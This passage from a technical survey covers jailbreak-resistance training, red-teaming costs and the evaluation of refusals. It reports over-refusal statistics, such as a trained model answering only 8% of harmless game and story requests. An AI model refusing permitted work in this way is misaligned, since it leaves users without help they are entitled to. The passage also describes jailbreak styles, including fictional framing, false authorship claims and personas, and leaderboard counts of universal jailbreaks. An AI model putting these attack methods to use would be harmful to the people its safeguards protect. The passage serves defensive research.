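| Model | Attack success, original | After imitation | After on-policy training | Mathematics score, original → on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% | 89.2% → 88.6% |
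| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% | 80.8% → 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.6% → 88.4% |

(In their main text, Han and colleagues give lower figures for imitation on the two Qwen models, about 12% and 4%. On-policy training comes out ahead with either set.)

The perfect score for imitation on gpt-oss-20b is misleading because that training also cut the model's mathematics score from 90.6% to 6.8%, and a model that impaired can hardly write useful instructions for anything, harmful or not. On-policy training did much less damage to that model, but its side effects were larger than the word "minimal" in the paper's title suggests. Qwen3-8B lost over 20 points in mathematics and 19 on graduate-level science questions, and all three models lost between 8 and 16 points on the strictest measure of instruction following.

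The method also can't teach the model to refuse a harmful request that it already answers when asked plainly, because the frozen copy's harmful answer would become the target. All 100 pairs ended in a refusal, so the data had no examples of innocent role-play requests being answered. A developer could add pairs in which the plain request is harmless, with the frozen copy's helpful answer as the target.

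The attack tests used new harmful requests but the same role-play style. MART, CHASE and ReSI used other models, attacks and graders, so we can't tell from their attack success rates which design is best. All four designs greatly reduced attack success, and it is more useful to compare their effects on harmless requests.

### Why attack training causes over-refusal

A model trained on a dataset made mostly of attacks may learn to refuse requests just because they are set in a novel or a game, since nearly every such request in the data ends in a refusal. Llama 2-Chat similarly came to refuse some harmless requests that contained words like "bomb".

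CHASE is the clearest recent case. After training, the model refused none of 100 ordinary instructions, which Markasserithodi and colleagues report as a false-refusal rate of 0%. They also ran XSTest, a public test with 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 that really are harmful. The model refused 99% of the harmful prompts but answered only 44.4% of the harmless ones. Its answers varied greatly by type:

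| Type of harmless request | Share answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy questions about public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with a second, innocent meaning | 44% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy questions about fictional characters | 16% |
| Safe contexts, such as games and stories | 8% |

Markasserithodi and colleagues don't give the original model's score on this test, so it may already have refused some of these requests before the training. But the pattern fits the attacks closely. The attacker had converged on fictional framings, and the only harmless examples in the target's training were ordinary instructions.

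Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the result by citing a finding that 98% of jailbreaks collected from real users relied on some form of pretending, and a remark by XSTest's creators that refusing unsafe requests in fictional settings may be worth accepting. This position is reasonable for a bank's customer-service assistant, but a general assistant that answers only 8% of harmless questions about games and stories would be little use to novelists and would annoy other users. The researchers acknowledge that the model refuses requests based on their framing and not the user's intent. They also give no over-refusal figures for the second and third rounds, so some of the further fall in attack scores may come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

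*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) shows that adding a large amount of ordinary helpful data doesn't stop models from refusing harmless requests. Its explanation is that models learn to associate refusal with particular cues, called *refusal triggers*, in the harmful training prompts. The researchers extracted these triggers and generated 248 harmless requests that contained them. Models trained with Alpaca, a general set of about 22,000 ordinary instructions, still refused many harmless requests. Training with the 248 matched requests gave a substantially better balance of safety and helpfulness, with about a ninetieth of the data.

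This also explains why the CHASE model did so well on ordinary instructions and so badly on XSTest. Its helpful training examples also came from Alpaca, as did the 100 ordinary instructions it was tested on. Those training examples could keep the model helpful on similar requests, but they couldn't teach it that a story may be innocent.

The refusals in the training data may matter as well as the requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) studies false refusals by analysing the structure of the responses used in safety training.

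### Measuring over-refusal

A model's over-refusal rate depends mainly on the prompts used to test it. The CHASE model's rate was 0% on one set of prompts and 56% on another, so testing with ordinary instructions alone is a very poor way to check whether attack training has caused over-refusal. A developer should test with harmless prompts that resemble the attacks in the latest training round.

The grader needs clear rules too. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o sorted each answer into full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal, and both kinds of refusal counted as over-refusal. It didn't check whether the answer was correct, so a wrong answer with no refusal counted as compliance. Capability tests are needed to catch wrong answers.

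Safety and compliance also have to be judged together, because a model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything or a perfect compliance score by refusing nothing. Irpan and colleagues chose between versions of their models by the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is lower than the ordinary average when the scores are unequal. The CHASE model's scores of 99.0% and 44.4% on XSTest have an ordinary average of 72% but a harmonic mean of 61%, so a model that scored 70% on both would be preferable by the harmonic mean.

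### Reducing over-refusal

The most direct remedy for unnecessary refusals is to pair each attack with a similar harmless request. When an update makes the model refuse too much, Zheng and colleagues' system generates one harmless request for each harmful prompt, keeping the framing and replacing only the harmful content. It can then show the model the harmless requests two or three times as often. DeepSeek-V4-Flash trained on 5,447 harmful and 1,273 harmless requests in each of its first two rounds, and on 2,381 harmful and 4,339 harmless ones in the third. It finished with fewer unnecessary refusals than it started with.

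Pairing harmful requests with harmless look-alikes doesn't always prevent unnecessary refusals. Zheng and colleagues also tested A3, an earlier method that pairs requests in much the same way as ReSI. A3 lowered Qwen's rate of full answers to harmless requests from 96.0% to 91.6%, whereas ReSI raised it to 98.8%. The difference may arise because ReSI checks each update and rejects the bad ones, but each method was run only once, so it's hard to be sure. On Ministral, the most vulnerable model at the start, ReSI led to fewer successful attacks and fewer unnecessary refusals than either A3 or MAGIC, a method that trains an attacker and a defender against each other.

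The reward matters as much as the data. CHASE's reward gave any refusal at least 0.55 and any compliance 0, which makes sense only if every prompt is harmful. In ReSI's reinforcement-learning method, a safe answer to a harmful request earns 1. An answer to a harmless request must be safe and comply fully to earn a reward, so a polite refusal earns 0.

Safe completions, the approach of Yuan and colleagues, let a model give a partial answer instead of either refusing or fully complying. For example, a novelist who wants a convincing poisoning scene can get the scene without a usable recipe. MART's helpfulness cut-off was a cruder version of the same idea. Both methods still need harmless requests in the training data, because without them the model isn't trained to give full answers.

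### When to add a filter instead

Retraining changes the whole model, so developers have to repeat all the safety and capability tests after each repair. If a jailbreak is already spreading among users, a developer may not want to wait that long. The developer can instead update a filter, which doesn't change the model's mathematical ability or tone. Filters suit narrow areas where the harm is severe and the content rules are clear. They don't help with a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can run the model without the filter.

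Developers can build a filter from the content rules with few real attacks. For the library, the staff would list what to block, such as the culprit's name, and what related content to allow, such as a discussion of clues or the history of detective fiction. A language model would then write thousands of examples of each kind and rewrite them in other languages and known attack styles. The developer trains the filter on these labelled examples. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers (2025) this way, and the "constitution" is the set of written rules. When a rule changes, the developer generates new examples and retrains the filter.

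The filter adds computation to every conversation, including harmless ones. If it has a tenth as many parameters as the main model and reads every token once, it adds very roughly a tenth to the computation. One way to reduce this is to screen everything with a classifier that needs little computation and send only suspicious conversations to one that needs more, as Anthropic does in the successor to its original system. Another is to have the classifier read the main model's internal activations, which the model has already computed. OpenAI added classifiers of this kind for GPT-5.6 to detect cyber misuse.

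False alarms are usually the bigger problem. Suppose the library's assistant receives a million requests a day, and 100 of them are attempts to get an ending. A filter that catches 95% of the attempts and blocks 0.5% of the other requests will stop 95 attempts and about 5,000 innocent requests. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it would still block about five innocent requests for every attempt it stops.

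A developer can reduce this by being strict only where the risk is higher. For accounts it considers risky, OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests and gives its monitoring systems more context. OpenAI still expected the safeguards at launch to cause more friction than it ultimately wants. They may interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks that seem unrelated to security, and OpenAI plans to adjust them over time.

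A quick update needs very few real examples of an attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues (2024) started with as few as one observed example of each attack style, had a language model write many variations, and trained a filter on them. Han and colleagues took most of their role-play attacks from this project's dataset. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock rapid-response programme to investigate and address new findings about Astra.

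When a filter is trained quickly, it is easy to repeat the mistake that causes over-refusal. If every variation of an attack is framed as fiction and labelled "harmful", the filter may learn to block fiction, so it needs harmless look-alikes in its training data as much as the model does. The attacks the filter catches can then be added to the model's next round of training, along with their harmless look-alikes, so that the model learns to refuse the attacks without the filter's help.

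## What each route costs in labels, compute and time

For most teams, people's time costs far more than computing power. A single reinforcement-learning run on a model with 70 billion parameters needs a few hundred to a few thousand GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour), and renting those costs less than buying a modest batch of labels. Computing becomes the larger expense when a developer trains its own attacker on a large scale, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, or runs the training many times with long answers. Some steps have to wait for others, and spending more money doesn't remove that delay.

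### Published figures for human-feedback training

Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. To produce InstructGPT, training a model of the same size to imitate labellers' answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, so the two stages added 1.8% to the pretraining compute. These figures cover one run of each stage and leave out the reward model, the experimental runs and the labellers' pay. They are also for training the model to follow instructions in general, rather than to refuse harmful requests specifically.

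An outside estimate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the human-feedback stage at about 0.2% of pretraining compute, much lower than OpenAI's 1.6%. The lower figure is close to what training on the 256,000 practice answers alone would take. At 2,048 tokens each, that is about 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.18% of pretraining. OpenAI's figure is for a version that was also trained on ordinary pretraining text during this stage, so that the model wouldn't lose other skills. That text probably accounts for most of the difference. If so, preserving old abilities took several times as much compute as teaching new behaviour.

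OpenAI employed about 40 contractors and, to save money, collected only one label for most comparisons. Two contractors labelling the same comparison agreed about 73% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer, and each contractor independently finds it with the same probability, then a single label is right about 84% of the time. A majority vote of three would be right about 93% of the time but would cost three times as much.

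Ranking several answers at once costs less per comparison than judging each pair separately. A ranking of k answers contains k(k−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six. Because these pairs overlap, they are worth less than six separate judgements. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* points out another drawback for models that learn to score harm from both rankings and "safe" or "unsafe" labels. Ten answers give 45 pairs but only ten labels, and the pairs can outweigh the labels so heavily that a safe answer gets an unsafe score.

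Meta did not publish what it paid for Llama 2-Chat's 1.4 million comparisons. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, a newsletter post from shortly after the model's release, estimates about $8 million, or $5.60 per comparison, and $20 million to $45 million for the whole project. The newsletter's earlier estimate of around $20 million for the comparisons came from confusing prompts with turns of conversation.

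*The Economics of Alignment*, a personal blog post, uses a price of $0.30 to $0.67 per comparison, which would make Meta's bill $425,000 to $950,000. That price seems too low. Even if the labelling company kept nothing, 67 cents would pay for less than three minutes of work at $15 an hour. In that time, one of Meta's labellers would have to write a prompt, read two answers averaging about 230 tokens each and choose between them.

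Comparisons between a safe answer and an unsafe one cost even more, because they made up only 18% of Meta's safety comparisons. If safety comparisons cost the same $5.60 each as the rest, Meta paid about $31 for each safe-unsafe pair. The price presumably rises as a model improves, because fewer of its answers are unsafe.

Labels may well have cost Meta more than pretraining its largest model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. *The real cost of training Llama 2* estimates that renting processors for that pretraining would have cost $1.9 million to $6.1 million at August 2023 cloud prices. Both estimates are rough, and Meta's actual costs were different because it owned its processors.

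Labelling may also cost more than compute across the wider industry. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that spending on data labelling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training that year's leading models. The comparison is lopsided because it sets several labelling companies' revenue from all their customers against the training costs of a handful of models. It also covers labels of every kind, not just safety labels.

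### Published figures for red-teaming

Most of Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. At that rate, the 38,961 attacks in their dataset cost between $58,000 and $74,000, or $1.50 to $1.90 each. *SAFER-INSTRUCT* (Shi, Chen and Zhao, 2023) gives a matching figure of at least $60,000 for the crowdworkers. Platform fees, the researchers' time and running the models would add to this. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour, so the dataset took them at most about 3,900 hours.

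To avoid this expense, Shi and colleagues collected harmful text that people had already written, such as hate speech, and had a model work out what request might have produced each piece. GPT-4 then wrote a good answer to each request. It also screened out unsuitable items, leaving 10,254 of the 22,217 candidates, so each usable example took more than two candidates on average. A small model trained on these examples was less harmful than similar models trained on human safety labels. However, many of GPT-4's answers were the same one-line refusal, and a model trained on those will learn to refuse curtly.

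Running a competition can be cheaper than paying wages. The $40,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's contest in late 2025 comes to about 15 cents per attempt and $4.60 per successful attempt. These figures exclude the cost of building the scenarios, running 13 models and judging the results.

Experts cost more per hour than crowdworkers but may cost less per important finding. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, the universal jailbreak that took the UK AI Security Institute more than seven hours would have cost a little over $1,000 in labour. The same money would buy about 600 attacks from crowdworkers, and perhaps none of them would be universal.

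GPT-Red is the largest published example of automated red-teaming, and Wallace and colleagues call its training the largest documented safety run. They compare its compute only with that of production models and give no absolute figure, so outsiders can't work out what it cost. OpenAI used about as much compute to train this one attacker as for the entire reinforcement-learning stage of a production model, and training the earlier, weaker attackers took more. For comparison, human-feedback training as a whole took under 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute in 2022.

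### A budget for a 70-billion-parameter model

A rough budget lets us compare the two approaches. It assumes a model with N parameters, where N is 70 billion. Reading or writing one token takes about 2N operations, because the model multiplies and adds once for each parameter. Training on a token takes about 6N, because the model must read the token and then work out how to change the parameters, which takes about twice as many operations as reading. The budget also assumes that a processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and costs $3 an hour to rent.

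An RLHF run with 100,000 prompts and four 500-token answers per prompt generates 200 million tokens of answers. PPO uses four models of the same size: the assistant, the reward model, a frozen reference copy for the KL penalty, and a *value model*, which predicts how well an unfinished answer will score. Training reinforces answers that score better than the value model predicted.

| Step | Operations per token | GPU-hours |
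|---|---|---|
| Assistant writes the answers | 2N | 19 |
| Reference copy reads them | 2N | 19 |
| Reward model reads them | 2N | 19 |
| Value model reads them | 2N | 19 |
| Assistant trains on them | 6N | 58 |
| Value model trains on them | 6N | 58 |
| Total | 20N | 194 |

The total is 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations, which costs about $580. GRPO needs no value model because it compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. This saves 8N operations per token and cuts the run to 117 GPU-hours. Training the reward model on 100,000 comparisons adds about 29 GPU-hours.

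PPO takes much longer in practice than its operation count suggests. By that count, one pass of training on stored answers should take about 30% as much compute as PPO (6N against 20N). In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), however, methods that train on stored answers took 65 GPU-hours on 100,000 samples, or 9% of the 730 that PPO took. The researchers attribute most of PPO's extra time to processors waiting for one another and to slow answer generation. They also note that their PPO system wasn't fully optimised.

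Meta's PPO training also appears to have needed far more compute than the theoretical budget above. Each round on its 70-billion-parameter model used 512 answers and took about 330 seconds. Training normally needs around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, and running a model without training it needs two. Four models of this size, two of them in training, therefore need about 2.5 terabytes, or at least 32 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. If Meta's set-up was like this, 400 rounds took at least 1,170 GPU-hours for about 205,000 answers, compared with about 100 GPU-hours under that budget. Older GPUs explain some of the gap, but it is sensible to multiply the theoretical figure by ten before planning a real run.

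Engineers can fix some of that inefficiency, but it takes time. Meta's model at first generated text about 20 times too slowly because its weights were spread over many machines, so the team gathered the weights on each machine before generation. If an engineer costs $25,000 a month, which is also an assumption, a week spent on a problem like this costs about as much as ten theoretical runs.

Suppose there are 50,000 automated attacks, each with 20 queries to the target, and each query uses 2,500 tokens for the attacker's drafting, the target's reply and the grader's reading. At 2N operations per token, the attacks take 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or 243 GPU-hours. That costs about $730, or 1.5 cents per attack, excluding any training of the attacker.

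Training the attacker can cost far more than running the attacks. If it is trained on 500,000 attacks of the same length and writes 1,000 of the 2,500 tokens in each query, running the models takes 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, and training the attacker on its own text takes another 4.2 × 10²¹. The total is about 5,300 GPU-hours, which cost $16,000.

At Anthropic's rates from 2022, 50,000 attacks by crowdworkers would cost $75,000 to $95,000 and take up to 5,000 hours. Experts at $150 an hour would cost $750,000 if they worked as fast, but they would probably be slower, since a serious attack on a well-defended model can take hours. At one hour per attack, they would cost $7.5 million. A developer would more sensibly pay for a few hundred hours of expert work and use the results as starting points for an automated attacker.

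Almost all the expense of a repair comes from finding the attacks and deciding what the answers should have been. Retraining on the attacks takes little compute. Training a model to imitate good answers in 27,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take 8 GPU-hours, and that is about the largest number of examples that Zheng and colleagues used to repair one model. A regression test of 10,000 prompts would take about one GPU-hour.

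### When labour dominates and when compute does

The next table varies the assumptions. Human labels cost between $0.30 and $5.60 each. Where people check a model's work, they check either 2% of the labels, at the same prices, or 5% of the attacks, at two minutes each and $20 an hour. "Inefficient" means ten times the theoretical number of GPU-hours.

| Case | Compute | People |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, one run, 100,000 human labels | $670 | $30,000–560,000 |
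| RLHF, 20 inefficient runs, same labels | $120,000 | $30,000–560,000 |
| The same, with 10,000-token answers | $2.3 million | $30,000–560,000 |
| RLHF, one run, labels from a model | $760 | $600–11,000 |
| 50,000 attacks by crowdworkers | under $100 | $75,000–95,000 |
| 50,000 attacks by an untrained model | $730 | $1,700 |
| 50,000 attacks by a trained model | $17,000 | $1,700 |
| The same, inefficient | $170,000 | $1,700 |

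For a single RLHF run, the labels cost at least 40 times as much as the computing. A cheaper algorithm would hardly affect the total, whereas an interface that saved each labeller a minute would save thousands of dollars. Computing accounts for more of the total when a team reuses the same labels across many trial runs, as it must to choose the KL penalty or test data mixtures.

Long answers increase the computing bill even more. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they reply, which adds to the cost of computing but not of labelling, because labellers need not read the reasoning. A model with ten times as many active parameters likewise needs ten times the computing but no extra labelling.

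Using a model instead of people to label comparisons removes most of the labour. If the model reads 3,000 tokens per comparison, including the content rules, 100,000 comparisons take only 29 GPU-hours. Even a small human check can then cost more than running the model, but skipping it would end up costing more than it saves.

The choice between crowdworkers and a trained attacker depends on how many attacks the developer needs. If training costs F, a human attack costs h and an automated one costs a, the attacker pays for itself after

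F / (h − a)

attacks. With F at $16,000, h at $1.70 and a at 1.5 cents, that is about 9,500 attacks. With inefficient computing, it is about 103,000. A developer that tests new models every few months and reuses its attacker will soon pass either number, while a small team fixing one model might never do so.

The formula treats all attacks as equally useful, but a trained attacker model can produce thousands of near-copies. If a developer counts distinct attack styles instead, automated red-teaming can cost much more per finding. No published study gives the figure a developer would most want, the cost per new attack style for both people and models on the same target.

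### Why labels go stale

A preference label compares two particular answers. Suppose the library's assistant at first names the murderer in about half of its answers and refuses in the rest. The labellers prefer the refusals, and after a month of training the assistant never names anyone but has started dropping heavy hints. The old labels are still correct, but none of them compares a hint with a refusal. The reward model therefore has to extrapolate, and reinforcement learning will push the assistant towards whichever answer it scores higher.

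In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes two main challenges of preference data: the cost and complexity of collecting it, and the need for labels on the current model's answers. The second doesn't apply to example answers for a model to imitate, because they don't depend on what the model already writes.

For its weekly batches, Meta had the old and new versions of Llama 2-Chat answer the same prompts, so the labellers' choices both supplied training data and tested whether the new version was better, without extra labelling. Updating so often also caused problems. The third version, which had learned only from the second version's answers, got worse at writing rhymes. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

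Attacks stay useful longer than labels. An attack is a prompt, so a developer can run it on a new model, have a grader judge the answer and find out immediately whether it still works. Rerunning 50,000 stored attacks at 1,000 tokens each would take about 5 GPU-hours, or $15. Attacks that no longer work add little as training data, but they remain useful as regression tests. Comparisons can be refreshed only if a person or a model judges the new answers.

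Working attacks do become scarcer, however. In the MART experiments, the share of new attack prompts that succeeded fell from 30% to 10% over four rounds. If each attack costs 1.5 cents to make, that fall raises the cost of each successful attack from 5 cents to 15 cents. If a crowdworker writes each attack for $1.70, the same fall would raise it from about $5.70 to $17.

### What has to wait

According to Lambert, a smaller contract to buy human preference data from an outside company, worth about $500,000, might deliver weekly batches for six weeks. At $5.60 per comparison, that would buy about 89,000 comparisons. Developers have to book labellers weeks in advance for high-demand subjects such as mathematics and programming. They use the first batches partly to clarify the instructions, and usually throw away a larger share of them than of later ones. They aim for the data to visibly improve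 the model by the fourth or fifth week.

A developer can waste much of this money if its training software isn't ready when the first batch of data arrives. It can't tell the labellers what to change, so they keep comparing answers from a model that the developer may already want to replace. Postponing the work is hard because the labelling company has promised its people to other customers. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data they never used in a final model.

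Computing took up little of the time needed to develop Llama 2-Chat. According to Lambert, Meta collected data in 14 stages, which would take more than three months at one batch a week. A PPO run of 200 to 400 rounds on the largest model took between 18 and 37 hours.

Hiring more labellers shortens the work only up to a point. Suppose each round needs 20,000 comparisons at five minutes each, and that training, testing and deciding what to do next take another four working days. Forty labellers working 35 hours a week need about six days for the comparisons, so the round takes about ten days. Four hundred labellers finish the comparisons in just over half a day, but the round still takes more than four and a half days, so ten times as many people only roughly halve the time. A larger team may also label less consistently. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small so that they could communicate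 closely with contractors who did the work full time.

The fixed part of each round is hard to shorten because each step depends on the one before. The developer needs content rules before it can collect labels, labels before it can train a reward model, and a reward model before it can start reinforcement learning. People can label the new version's answers or look for attacks that still work only after that training has produced it. Much of the work within a step can happen in parallel. Labellers can judge different prompts, teams can attack the model in different areas, and the developer can test different training settings on separate groups of processors.

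Running the 50,000 attacks in the budget automatically on 64 processors would take about four hours in theory, while 50 crowdworkers would need nearly three weeks. The queries within a single attack still have to run in sequence, because each draft depends on the response to the previous one. At 50 tokens a second, 20 queries take about 17 minutes. Sending all 20 drafts at once would be faster, but the attacker couldn't revise after each response.

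Self-play updates the attacker and defender in the same run, so training doesn't have to wait for a batch of human work. There was still a longer cycle between products. Over about six months, OpenAI trained a series of increasingly strong attackers, using more compute each time, and used them in training every production model from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red was built from GPT-5.5, so its training could not start until that model existed. GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. More processors could have shortened either stage, but the two stages still had to happen in that order.

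## Testing refusals against attack styles left out of training

A model that refuses an attack from its training may have learned to recognise only that attack, not the purpose of the request. The developer therefore has to test it on attack styles left out of training, and has to choose those styles before training begins.

### Choosing what to leave out

Suppose the library's assistant has trained on attempts to get the endings of 200 novels. All the attempts were in English and used a fictional framing or misspelling. The staff can test it in four ways, changing one thing at a time.

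| Left out of training | Example | What a low success rate supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals | Fictional framings about 50 other novels | The assistant hasn't just memorised which novels to protect | It may be reacting to the framing |
| Attack styles | The same 200 novels, with a user who falsely claims to be the author | Refusals carry over to this disguise | Other disguises may work |
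| Languages | The same attacks in Korean | Refusals carry over to Korean | Languages with less training text may be weaker |
| Task domains | Fictional framings that ask for readers' borrowing records | The assistant has learned something broader than protecting endings | Domains with subtler rules may be harder |

If the staff changed the novel, the disguise and the language together, they couldn't tell which change had caused a failure. They also need to know how often each attack worked before training. Suppose both disguises originally worked on 60% of the novels. After training, the fictional framing works on 3% of the familiar novels and 5% of the new ones, but the false claim of authorship still works on 48%. The assistant has learned to resist fictional framings but has learned little about protecting endings in general.

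Near-copies can spoil any of these splits. A random division of the 63 near-copies from Gray Swan's competition would put some in training and others in the test, which would partly measure memorisation. Developers should keep each group of similar attacks on one side of the split. Combinations need the same care, because a new pairing of two familiar disguises isn't really a new style.

The number of styles tested matters more than the number of prompts. Ten thousand prompts in one unfamiliar style give a precise success rate for that style, but count as only one observation about unfamiliar styles in general. A developer with six styles can train six versions of the model, leaving a different style out of each, and test each version on the style left out. If each version needs a repair of 27,000 examples, all six take about 48 GPU-hours under the earlier budget, or less than $150.

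Only a model's developer can properly test refusals against attack styles left out of training, because outsiders rarely know what the model was trained on. Outsiders can still isolate the effect of style. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) rewrites harmful tasks from a standard safety test in styles drawn from the humanities, keeping the intent the same. Outsiders can also keep prompts secret. Scale AI uses a private set of prompts alongside the public ones in *Fortress*, its benchmark on national security and public safety, to prevent contamination.

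The harmful goals used in the test have to be clearly forbidden. According to *ClearHarm*, many questions in older benchmarks are ambiguous, and some developers' rules allow a model to answer them. Such an answer is counted as a successful attack even though the model has followed its rules.

### What to count

The simplest measure is the share of single attempts that succeed. An attacker can usually try again, however. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

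1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 2% and k at 50, that is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

Real attempts are seldom independent. If a model always complies on 2% of the goals and never on the rest, the attacker's success rate per attempt is 2%, but 50 attempts at each goal still succeed on only 2% of the goals. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) repeated 100 plainly worded harmful requests to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, which complied with five of them within five attempts. From that result, the formula would predict about 56 within 80 attempts, but the model complied with nine. Testers should therefore make the repeated attempts instead of calculating the result from a single one.

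Luo and Han also gave competing attacks of the same type the same number of queries, so an attack with several versions got fewer repetitions of each. Otherwise, the attack with the most versions can look strongest just because it had the most tries.

An attack may succeed on one goal by chance, so testers also look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many goals. To count these, they have to choose how many goals an attack must work on. They can then estimate how many hours or dollars it takes to find one.

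A different kind of test compares a model under attack with the same model under ordinary conditions. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI. Its main measure, the *Resilience Gap*, is the share of safe answers to plain prompts minus the share under attack, with the same grader for both. MLCommons reports that none of the 39 models it tested scored as well under attack as on ordinary safety.

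The gap should be read alongside the rate of safe answers under attack. A model that falls from 99% safe answers to 85% has a larger gap (14 points) than one that falls from 60% to 55% (5 points), but it is much safer under attack. A small gap also doesn't establish generalisation, because Goel and colleagues used widely known attacks and took the prompts from a practice set available to developers, not from MLCommons' hidden official set. They tested only open-weight models and reported the results anonymously, as MLCommons does for benchmarks still in development.

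MLCommons (2026) has since prioritised covering every branch of its list of attack types and building the attacks as code that others can check and rerun. Repeatable attacks make results comparable from year to year, but developers can also train models on those attacks.

### When known attacks stop working

Public attacks lose their value as a test once developers have patched them. Luo and Han tried three well-known attacks that tell the model to adopt a fixed persona. Within five attempts, these broke GPT-4o on none of the 100 goals and Claude Sonnet 4 on at most one. The same requests undisguised succeeded on seven goals with GPT-4o and five with Claude Sonnet 4. The personas made refusal more likely, probably because, as Luo and Han suggest, newer models have had safety training against them. Other disguises still worked well, and the most effective one broke GPT-4o on 98 goals and Claude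 Sonnet 4 on 60, though with 36 attempts instead of five.

A fall in the number of old jailbreaks that still work does not show that refusals generalise better. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that the security company 0DIN found 130 previously known jailbreaks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. Better generalisation could explain the fall, but so could patches for those particular attacks or new filters. 0DIN also lost access to Fable 5 before it had finished testing.

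### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, ran the most detailed public comparison of this kind in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request by themselves, and the rest strengthen an attack, change its format or add a fixed follow-up message. The 67 techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, from which the team drew 1,000 at random. One experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

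The team adapted public attacks instead of copying them, because companies patch the exact wordings that circulate widely. The test therefore measures somewhat more than whether a model refuses memorised prompts. But most of the underlying ideas were public, so developers may well have trained on them, and the results can't show how a model handles a style of attack absent from its training.

The test used 360 harmful goals, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half include an explicit harmful purpose. The other half are requests for technical information that is dangerous whatever the stated purpose, which avoids much of the ambiguity in older benchmarks.

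Trying 1,500 attacks on 360 goals and four models would take 2.16 million attempts, so Timm and colleagues screened the attacks in three stages. For each model and domain, an attack first had to work on four of eight goals, then on 12 of 24 new ones, and finally on 54 of all 72. An attack that reached this final success rate of at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain. The first stage took 240,000 attempts and would pass about 97% of attacks that work 75% of the time.

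| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The expert's attacks were far more efficient. On Grok 4.5, 77% of them were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. They mostly worked best in the same domains as the random attacks, so a cheap random search gave a fair idea of which domains were weak. Both sets of attacks used the same 67 techniques, which makes this overlap less surprising.

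*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the group's press release, adds the two columns and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. They are distinct combinations, but many share techniques, so Grok 4.5 doesn't have 448 separate weaknesses.

The dollar figures also depend on how they are calculated. The $58 is FAR.AI's average spending per jailbreak in the random search, which implies a total of about $3,700 for the 63 jailbreaks found. An attacker can stop after finding one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who screens attacks one by one, and corrected for overlap between the attacks. On cyber misuse, that method gives $206 for Grok 4.5, whereas *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24, apparently using the simple average. Both figures assume that the attacker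 already has FAR.AI's software. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried, so it is more trustworthy than any of the prices.

### How the grader moves the results

FAR.AI used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, to grade whether each answer complied, whether it addressed the attacker's goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack counted as successful only if the answer passed all three checks. Staff then labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the grader had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers.

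Those figures reflect a second check of the 84 answers on which the grader and the staff had disagreed. The first figures were 28.5% and 2.9%. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise measured agreement but not lower it, so the grader's true error rates may be somewhat higher than the final figures.

The missed jailbreaks make the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. If an attack truly works on a share t of the goals and the grader's errors fall evenly, its measured success rate is

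0.764t + 0.023(1 − t).

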